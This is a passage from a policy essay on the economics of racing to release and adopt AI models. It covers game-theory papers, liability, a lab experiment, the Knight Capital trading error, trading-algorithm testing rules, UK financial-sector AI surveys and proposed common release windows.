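Developers also learn from their rivals' releases. If the risks of their models are closely correlated and tests are unreliable, the best way for a developer to find out whether its model is safe is to let a competitor release a similar one first.

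Suppose the chance of danger is 24%, tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the first firm to release keeps 55% of the market. If both firms test first, each expects $18.6 million. If both release early, each expects $22 million, because they learn for certain whether the models are safe before the second period. If only one releases early, it expects $9.8 million, while the firm that waits expects $34.2 million because it gets the same information without the early risk. So both firms wait, and each expects $3.4 million less than if both had released early.

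Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It reduces the firms' combined profits but may be better for everyone else. In the example, waiting is still better for society if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about five times the benefit of a safe model in one period. More generally, they find that if the harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither firm releases before testing.

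The paper also finds that firms tend to race when their models are moderately likely to be dangerous. When the risk is higher, they tend to wait for each other, and when it is very high, they wait because releasing is not worth the risk even for an industry acting as one. Better tests have a mixed effect, and the problems of racing and of waiting for each other are mostly worst when tests are of middling quality.

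The model leaves out limited release, a middle course that developers actually take. Anthropic and OpenAI both found new problems by letting a limited group use an AI system under close watch, and a firm that can learn this way has less need to experiment on the public or wait for a rival to do so. The model also assumes that withdrawing a dangerous AI system prevents further damage. That is plausible for a service running on the developer's own computers, but not for a system that people have already downloaded. If withdrawal doesn't stop the harm, learning from a release is worth less and testing first is worth more.

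### What liability can and can't correct

Competition isn't the only reason to release too early. A monopolist will also do so if it pays for little of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that its timing matches society's interest when

*liability* / *total harm* = *profit* / *total benefit*.

A developer should be liable for the same share of a model's harm as it keeps of the benefit. If a safe model earns its developer $100 million and is worth another $200 million to customers, the developer keeps a third of the benefit, so it should be liable for a third of the harm. That would be $1 billion if a catastrophe would cost $3 billion. With less liability, the developer would release models too early, and with more, it would hold back models that are worth the risk.

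The same condition gives two competing firms a joint financial incentive to release AI safely, but it doesn't stop them from racing, because each still wants to take customers from the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend reducing the reward for being first or making the firms' technologies less alike. They suggest public support for open models and more computing power for academics. Where that isn't enough, they favour direct rules on risky releases, such as the EU's AI Act.

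Two firms with perfect tests would have no reason to race if releasing early brought no extra customers, because *G* would be zero. This result is the best theoretical support so far for applying timing rules to AI. It assumes that untested releases are already unprofitable because firms have to pay for the harm they cause. If firms don't pay enough, they will release early with or without a rival. Liability for a catastrophe is hard to collect, since a company can't pay more than it has.

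### More firms, and a danger they share

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

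Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. The researchers also found that if one firm could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. If this is right, Anthropic's old pledge may have been more useful than the company came to think.

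Commitments are easier to keep when everyone fears the same disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is unstable, and the firms keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both stable, much as in the fear-of-missing-out case.

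Competing developers' restraint depends on the risk to their own profits. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals and its developer stayed in business, the danger might be severe for patients but low for the firm. Developers are therefore least likely to hold back a release when the harm would fall mostly on other people.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Hiding a model is possible in practice. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published the model's system card.

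### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

Developers in these models rush because they want the prize for themselves and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. A timing rule acts on the first reason, so it would help to know how much of the rush that reason explains.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the reasons developers release AI too early. Gan considers three developers moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its model more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and each developer is more likely to win the earlier it reaches the more advanced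 AI.

Gan asked how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard (a measure of the chance of catastrophe) before a developer would accept the delay. If a common rule bound all three, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because the only cost of waiting is that the money comes later. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it demands three times as much, 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5%:

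0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

Racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If they acted separately but gained no competitive advantage from speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

These results are less precise than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research and that the prize makes up half of what is at stake. He then calculated how strong the contest would have to be for developers to choose that speed. The 7.5% is therefore whatever is needed to explain the assumed speed after accounting for the other two motives, and is not based on data about actual competition.

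The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. The contest explained 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when Gan removed it first, but only 39% when he first made each developer count all of the danger it added. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make developers choose the assumed speed.

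Developers release AI too early because there is a prize for being first and because they don't pay for all the harm they may cause, and these two motives multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. So a rule that reduced the prize would probably do a lot of good if developers pay for little of the harm, and less if they already pay for most of it.

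Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about one company setting an example. When one of the three developers in his model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

### What people do when a rival cuts corners

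The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a small version of the race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and asked each to play a company developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

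The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with the maximum at 90%, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe just once while the other always chooses Safe, the first player wins by half a step and expects about 99 points, even after allowing for the setback. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects fewer than 7 points.

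The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them.

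The clearest other pattern was imitation. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This fits Choi and colleagues' fear-of-missing-out case, in which one firm's rushing makes it more attractive for the other to rush.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or even reversed. In the simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly *more* likely to play Unsafe. Since the researchers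 looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, the result on falling behind is best treated as a hypothesis for further testing.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident would hurt other people. A lead of half a step was enough to win the entire prize, so the reward for being first was nearly as extreme as it is on a stock exchange.

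### How much is it worth to be first?

The case for slowing this race depends on how large the reward for winning it is, and none of the four models estimates that from customer behavior. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large reward. Early users supply data that improve the AI model, which then attracts more users. Customers who have built an AI model into their daily work may find it expensive to switch. A better AI model also helps its developer build the next one.

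Hagiu and Wright (2025) argue that the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if a model soon learns most of what it can from its users. The third reason doesn't depend on releasing first. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code. A developer gets that benefit as soon as its own staff can use the model, so it can delay a public release without losing the benefit.

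The argument for releasing early therefore depends mainly on whether customers stay with the developer that reached them first. A customer with accounts at several developers can send each new task to the best model available, so an early release wins its business only briefly. A hospital that has connected one model to its records and trained its staff on it will probably stay longer, even when something better comes out. The useful figures would be the number of customers of each kind and the share of their spending that moves when a rival releases a better model. In the table above, the difference between 55% and 65% of the market is enough to make both developers reckless instead of careful.

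Leads between developers may also be short. Anthropic's recent models came out ten to twelve weeks apart, and if rivals release as often, a developer that is first in March may be second by June. A short lead may matter much less in AI than on an exchange, where being a few microseconds faster guarantees that a trader wins. In Gan's fitted contest, which gives a rough estimate, a month's head start over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 35%, and a twelve-week head start raises it to 38%.

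Even a small advantage can justify shortening a safety test when the prize is enormous. If the prize were worth $300 billion, the extra chance of winning it by releasing one month earlier would be worth about $5 billion. Developers also can't know in advance which customers will stay, so they must act on what they believe. A company that wrongly expects the first release to win the market will hurry as much as one that is right.

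## When a firm gains by adopting the newest AI first

If a new model makes a bank or a software company better at its work, the company may start using it before finishing its own tests, for fear that a competitor will adopt it first. Changing market rules can weaken that temptation only where the gain comes from adopting early.

### Being faster and being right

Traders can also profit from understanding information better than others do, which is the *reward for judgement*. A trader can earn both this and the reward for being first on a single trade, but only the reward for judgement would remain if everybody acted at the same moment.

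Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares of a company at $100.02 when the company publishes a long and confusing statement. Most trading firms will conclude that the shares are now worth $100.10. One firm uses a new AI model to value them, correctly, at $100.30. If that firm buys before anyone else, it pays $100.02 a share and makes $28. If its rivals have already pushed the price up to $100.10, it makes $20. So $8 of the $28 comes from being first, and the other $20 comes from valuing the shares more accurately.

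A batch auction removes the $8 gain but leaves the $20 gain. Everyone who has read the statement in time bids up to $100.10. The firm with the better model bids slightly more and gets the shares at about that price, whether its order came first or last. An asymmetric speed bump has much the same effect because it gives the market maker time to replace the old offer with one near $100.10, at which the firm can still buy.

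A trading firm's new model might only read faster, reaching the same $100.10 as everyone else half a second sooner. The firm's $8 gain then comes directly from the market maker, as in the familiar speed race, and a market rule should reduce the incentive to adopt the model untested.

The rule would need a longer interval, though, because one that ends a race to build faster cables may be far too short to end a race to read the news faster. Half a second is a huge lead on an exchange. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the firm could trade on the news in five auctions before its rivals could. With Taiwan's old five-second auctions, the lead would still matter for a tenth of all news. Reducing that to one piece of news in a thousand would require auctions more than eight minutes apart.

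A firm whose model forecasts better is a harder case. Its $20 also comes from other traders, those who sold too cheaply, but its buying moves the price towards $100.30, which helps anyone who relies on the price being right. Batch auctions and speed bumps give this firm no reason to delay deployment. They may even make it more eager to deploy, because a firm that can't get ahead with a faster cable might spend the money on a better model, as Mannix's fishing crews bought something else when regulators restricted their gear.

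Better judgement also stops being an advantage once rivals have a similar model. When every firm's model gives an estimate of $100.30, the firms again race one another to the same trade. A trading firm therefore has a reason to adopt a better forecaster early, even on an exchange where being microseconds faster gives no advantage. Only a rule about when firms may use the model would change that.

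### A network to defend and software to write

A company defending its computers is racing against attackers. Suppose criminals will get a model good at finding software flaws in nine weeks, and a bank needs twelve weeks to find and fix its own flaws with a similar model. The bank will be exposed for three weeks if it starts today and for six if it starts three weeks later.

Most of the bank's gain from starting early is a net gain because it comes from preventing damage, though some of that damage may shift to other banks if criminals pick an easier target. A rule that made all banks start together would do little to reduce the pressure to hurry, because criminals wouldn't obey it. British authorities are pushing firms to move faster on defence. FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026) reports a joint statement in which the Bank of England, the Financial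 Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury warned that firms that underinvest in basic security will become more exposed as better models arrive.

The bank can still limit the risk by having the untested model search a copy of its software for flaws and leaving people to make the repairs. Letting the model change settings on the live network is much riskier and probably isn't needed to get most of the early benefit.

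Suppose a software company can adopt a new model that helps its staff write code faster, or spend a month testing it first. Adopting it now saves $50,000 of staff time and wins $30,000 of business from competitors that don't have the model yet. Skipping the tests adds a 6% chance of a $1 million mistake, an expected loss of $60,000, so the company still comes out $20,000 ahead. If a rule took away the $30,000, skipping the tests would leave the company $10,000 behind, so it would test.

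If staff savings were $70,000 instead, the company would skip the tests even if it had no competitors at all. Reducing the reward for being first changes the decision only when

*new gain* < *expected loss* < *new gain* + *gain from rivals*.

The expected loss here includes only what the company itself would pay. If its customers would bear half of the $1 million, the company counts an expected loss of only $30,000 and skips the tests in every version of the example. There is also no exchange between software companies and their customers, so nobody can declare two companies tied.

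### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital is the best-documented case of a firm harmed by rushing software into a market, though the software was not AI. Knight was a broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On July 3, 2012, the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, which was meant to attract small investors' orders and would open 29 days later, on August 1. Knight wrote new software so that its customers could take part.

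The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight added the new code to its order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. The new software also reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

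Knight's technicians began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked their work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

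Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Once trading began, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which set off Power Peg there too. The account where the unwanted shares were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router.

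The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the trading error, and it fined Knight $12 million. The loss had already pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the July after the error.

The common start date probably mattered, though the evidence is circumstantial. The SEC blamed Knight's controls, not the start date. Knight seems to have thought it was ready, since it may have begun work while the scheme was still a proposal, and it took the sensible precaution of installing the code in stages. But brokers had nothing to gain by starting early, while a late start looked like failure and risked losing customers to brokers that started on August 1. The scheme ran as a 12-month trial,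 so Knight could have taken another week to check its eight servers and missed only about 2% of the trial.

A shared date can also make failures coincide. Knight's faulty orders alone moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% and made up over half the trading in them. If two or three other brokers had made similar mistakes that morning, their errors would have reached the same market within the same hour.

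### Rules for testing trading software

American regulators already had a rule for this sort of accident. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect the next July. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit, and to review those controls regularly. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

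Knight's compliance staff concluded that the company complied, but they had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The following March, its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this wasn't the same as certifying that it complied. The case was the SEC's first enforcement of the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

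The American rule is mainly about stopping bad orders before they reach the market, while European law deals more directly with untested software. Under standards known as RTS 6, a firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and again after any material change, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains. The firm must also run stress tests and assess itself every year. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that systems must cope with twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months, and that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others.

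Unlike a batch auction, a duty to test leaves the profit from being early in place. But every firm has to spend time on tests before collecting it, so a careful firm loses less ground to its rivals. A firm can still get ahead by testing faster, which is fine, or by testing badly, which is why enforcement matters.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. The FCA, which enforces Britain's version of the standards, reviewed ten trading firms in 2025. It found improvements since 2018 but also material weaknesses in testing, compliance oversight and surveillance for market abuse, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* says that most firms understood their duties well but differed significantly in how far they met them. Enforcement has also been uneven in the EU. In its February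 guidance on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) named testing among the areas where national supervisors had diverged.

Checking whether ten firms follow a rule is much easier than finding out how many accidents the rule has prevented. Losses as large as Knight's are rare with or without the rule, so a few years without one would be little evidence that the rule works.

Applying the European duty to AI could require frequent testing. CMS reports that a material change includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk profile, and replacing the AI model inside a trading system would almost certainly qualify. At the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, a firm that switched to every new model would have to retest its system four or five times a year.

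### Fast to adopt, slow to let go

The best recent evidence on adopters comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. Of the 196 responding firms, 86% were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that different firms had responded each time, so the trend is approximate.

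Just over half of the firms, 105, answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Four in five had some. They gave them very different amounts of freedom:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Help people make decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for some actions | 22% |
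| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. Even JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, all large trading businesses, don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on reporting by the Financial Times.

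The most common agents were for office productivity and coding, so most of these firms resemble the software company more than the sniper. Lloyds found similar evidence in a September 2025 survey. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that 59% of the financial institutions surveyed saw measurable productivity gains from AI, up from 32% a year earlier. If much of the gain is saved staff time, new trading rules would do little to slow adoption.

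Banks' own caution and procedures also slow their adoption of AI. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers about what was holding them back. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that their risk departments were cautious, which could delay new AI systems, and that participants disagreed about whether this much caution was right. Contract negotiations with AI suppliers and data protection assessments took time too. These firms are regulated and have a great deal to lose, so they are a poor guide to how a small software company behaves.

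DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the full survey had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of running systems, and around half reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

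Those assurances may not cover the way a bank will use the model. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI says that the evaluations developers publish before release "maybe have not been representative" of where the models have been used. He was drawing on accidents during developers' internal tests, so his comment supports testing by adopters more than it shows that a particular product is unsafe.

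Banks' traditional testing methods don't transfer easily, either. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings said that the usual approach, which depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, wouldn't last as AI agents spread. Several wanted to focus more on testing results and limiting what the whole system can do. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), an industry group adds that the models in such a system can be updated independently of one another, so a bank might test a system thoroughly and be running a somewhat different one two months later.

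Some dangers won't appear in any single firm's tests. If twenty trading firms adopt the same model, they may all sell the same shares at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is planning tests of this kind of herding. Members of an industry group suggested that supervisors ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe, test and contain what AI systems do, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

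Firms reported all these figures themselves. The figures show how many firms use AI and how much freedom they give it, but not how soon after a model's release a firm first uses it, or which tests the firm completes before then. Without that information, it is hard to tell a firm that adopts quickly because it tests efficiently from one that doesn't test.

### Three months ahead of the central bank

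Some adopters get a model months before others because the developer chooses them. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the cyber risk from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Selected banks could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve itself went without access for at least three months while other institutions began patching.

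Governments can make access more unequal. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's general release, Anthropic disabled some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an American export control directive (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*, 2026). A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, still had Mythos Preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access.

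The government allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5 in late June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with extra safeguards by July 1. A business that had rebuilt its work around Fable 5 in those first three days could have lost it for nearly three weeks, a risk of early adoption that no safety test would have revealed.

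Grayscale argued that staggering Bitcoin funds gives the companies that start early an unfair advantage. That objection applies only partly to this kind of access. A bank that repairs its software three months early takes little from its competitors, and its customers are safer. Making it wait until the Federal Reserve or ENISA also had the model would have left the flaws open for longer. Banks without access still have a grievance, because criminals may turn to them instead. Giving more defenders the model would help these banks more than delaying everyone, but each additional user is another place from which the model could leak.

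If a bank used the same three months to forecast share prices, it would gain largely at other traders' expense, and the case for equal access would be much stronger. Restricting partners to defensive work prevents this use as long as Anthropic can tell what they are doing with the model.

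## Common release dates for AI models

In a batch auction, traders who arrive close together count as tied. The AI counterpart would be a *release window*, a common date on which developers may release models they have submitted since the previous date. If two developers finish three weeks apart but both have to wait for July 1, the earlier one gains no customers by finishing first.

### A calendar for new models

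Suppose release windows open every January 1 and July 1. A developer trains its model, completes the stated tests and registers the results. If it finishes in March, it waits until July 1 and releases alongside every other developer that has finished since January. A developer that finishes on July 2 waits until January 1.

Common release dates are mainly a hypothetical for working out how batching would affect AI releases, but one published proposal comes close. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a forum post, would put all frontier developers on the same yearly schedule. On January 1, a regulator raises the limit on how large a training run may be, and companies that have registered their plans start training. The regulator treats all models submitted by June 30 as tied and handles later ones in the order they arrive. It tests the tied models for up to six months, and those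 that pass can go on sale on December 31.

The post argues that a company would gain nothing by cutting corners to finish training in a month. That seems right, but the company would probably spend the other five months making its model more capable, because a better model would still win more customers on December 31.

### What happens to a two-month lead

The rule for batch auctions also applies to AI release dates. If a developer finishes *d* before its rival and release dates are *L* apart, a release date falls between the two finishes in *d*/*L* of cases. With a two-month lead and release dates six months apart, the lead still matters a third of the time. Reducing that to a tenth would require release dates 20 months apart. An exchange can easily make the interval between auctions a thousand times longer than a typical lead, but with a two-month lead, that ratio would put release dates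 167 years apart.

The gaps between the top developers may be shorter than two months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index where 8 points recently corresponded to about four months of progress. Between February 5 and April 23, 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released six leading models that all scored within 3 points of one another, a gap of roughly six weeks. But the index measures general ability, and a developer can be much further ahead in one area or with a model it hasn't released.

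Windows also lengthen any lead that spans a release date, because a developer that misses the date by a day falls six months behind. A two-month lead gives a one-in-three chance of a six-month head start and otherwise none, so the average head start is still two months. A longer head start may be worth more in AI, unlike on an exchange, where the first sniper gets the same $8 however far behind the second one is.

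In the contest that Gan fitted, a two-month head start over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize by 3.4 percentage points without windows. With six-month windows, a third of the gain from a six-month head start is 3.5 points, so windows would barely change the reward for being first. They work much better if customers mostly stay with whoever reached them first, even by a day.

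### Two developers without windows

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models that more favourable case. Two firms each start developing a model on the same day and decide when to release it. Each model gets better and safer the longer its firm works on it, but by less each month. Profits count for less the later they come. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market, however short its lead, and firms that release together split the market equally.

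Say that quality after *t* months is

1 − exp(−0.1*t*),

so it starts at zero and approaches one, which stands for a perfect model. A perfect model would be worth $1 billion to a firm that had the whole market today, and profits lose 2% of their value a month. A firm that releases at month *t* then earns

$1 billion × share × quality × exp(−0.02*t*).

A firm with no rival would release at 17.9 months, when another month of improvement is worth as much as the delay costs. Suppose instead there are two firms, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. Once one has released, the other no longer has to race, so it can wait until 17.9 months, when its 40% is worth $233 million. The first can't wait that long, because its rival would release before it. Each firm would try to release slightly before the other until going first is worth no more than going second, which happens at 5.7 months.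 One firm releases then, the other releases at 17.9 months, and each earns $233 million.

Qi also writes that both firms release on the early date, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks. But two firms that both released at 5.7 months would earn only $194 million each, and either could earn more by waiting. The example here therefore follows Qi's other account, in which the second firm waits. Still, the November releases suggest that real developers may not wait a year after a rival releases first.

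### The same developers with windows

Now suppose the firms can release only at months 6, 12, 18 and so on, and can keep improving their models until the next release date. The table shows what one firm earns, in millions of dollars.

| What the firm does | First firm gets 60% | First firm gets 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No windows: goes first or second | 233 | 175 |
| Releases alone at month 6 | 240 | 280 |
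| Releases at month 6 with its rival | 200 | 200 |
| Releases alone at month 12 | 330 | 385 |
| Releases at month 12 with its rival | 275 | 275 |
| Releases at month 18 with its rival | 291 | 291 |
| Releases at month 18 after its rival has gone first | 233 | 175 |

In the 60% column, a firm earns more by releasing at month 12 than by waiting, whatever its rival does: $275 million rather than $233 million if the rival also releases, and $330 million rather than $291 million if it doesn't. Both firms can predict this at month 6. Releasing alone then would earn a firm $240 million, while waiting for month 12 earns $275 million. If the rival does release at month 6, waiting until month 18 earns $233 million rather than $200 million. So both firms wait for month 12, and each earns $42 million more than it would without windows.

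Raising the reward for being first to 70% makes firms release earlier. Without windows, the first firm releases at 3.1 months. With windows, a firm that releases alone at month 6 earns 280, slightly more than the 275 from waiting, so both firms release at month 6 and earn 200. This is more than the 175 they would earn without windows, but each firm would have preferred that both wait until month 12.

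The firms gain in both cases, but the public gets one model later and the other sooner:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 60%: release month without → with windows | 5.7 → 12 | 17.9 → 12 |
| 60%: quality | 0.44 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.70 |
| 70%: release month without → with windows | 3.1 → 6 | 17.9 → 6 |
| 70%: quality | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.83 → 0.45 |

Customers of the first firm wait 6.3 months longer at 60% and 2.9 months longer at 70%. Customers of the second firm get their model 5.9 months sooner at 60% and 11.9 months sooner at 70%, but in a worse state, because a firm that hopes to tie can't take its time the way a firm that has already lost the race can.

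This can cancel the safety benefit. In Qi's example, a model's harm is the square of the gap between its quality and one. Windows cut the two models' combined harm from 0.35 to 0.18 when the first firm gets 60%, but raise it from 0.57 to 0.60 when that firm gets 70%. Qi counts each model's harm in full, however few people use it. If harm depends on the number of users, windows also help at 70%, reducing it from 0.39 to 0.30.

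The spacing of the windows also matters. At 60%, both firms wait only until month 9 if windows are three months apart. If windows are monthly, the firms race again, with one releasing at month 6 and the other at month 18. At 70%, yearly windows would make both firms wait until month 12, which would reduce harm to 0.18 but delay the first model by nearly nine months compared with having no windows.

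In practice, testers also need time with a finished model. If the firms had to hand over a frozen version two months before each window, both would still choose month 12 at 60%, with a quality of 0.63 and a profit of $249 million. (Qi finds that a compulsory delay can backfire when a developer has to stop improving its model while it waits.)

Real races have more than two firms. Qi concludes that each extra firm makes the first release earlier, but this assumes that the winner's share stays the same while the losers split the rest. Under that assumption, with three firms and a 60% share for the winner, the first release comes at 2.3 months. If the winner instead gets 1.5 times as much as each rival, the same ratio as a 60/40 split between two firms, the first release stays at 5.7 months regardless of the number of firms.

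### Rushing to catch the date

In Qi's model, firms can always be ready when a window opens. Suppose instead that a developer's tests will finish on July 15, two weeks after the window. Skipping those two weeks of tests would gain it two weeks without windows, but six months with them. A developer whose tests finish on June 10 has three weeks to spare and would gain no time by skipping tests. Windows therefore concentrate the temptation to skip tests on the developers that are nearly ready, rather than removing it. Batch auctions have a small version of this problem. Traders may still compete on speed to submit just before a batch ends, which Mavroudis and Melton call "bang the close."

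An outside tester could stop this by deciding when the tests are complete, but it would also be under pressure and would get all its work at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If one team needs a month for each model, five models submitted on the same day take five months. *Rolling Thresholds* suggests the regulator's staff could design new tests in the quiet half of the year.

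A common release date also requires a rule for what happens when the testers run late. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed American framework in which the government's evaluator can't block a release, and developers may go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline. Combined with a common date, that rule could put several partly tested models on the market at the same time. Making a late model wait for the next common date would be safer, but the developer would lose six months of sales because of the testers' delay. A compromise would let a late model out a month or two after it passes, which would discourage developers from being late on purpose without turning a two-week testing delay into a six-month wait.

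### Updates, previews and private use

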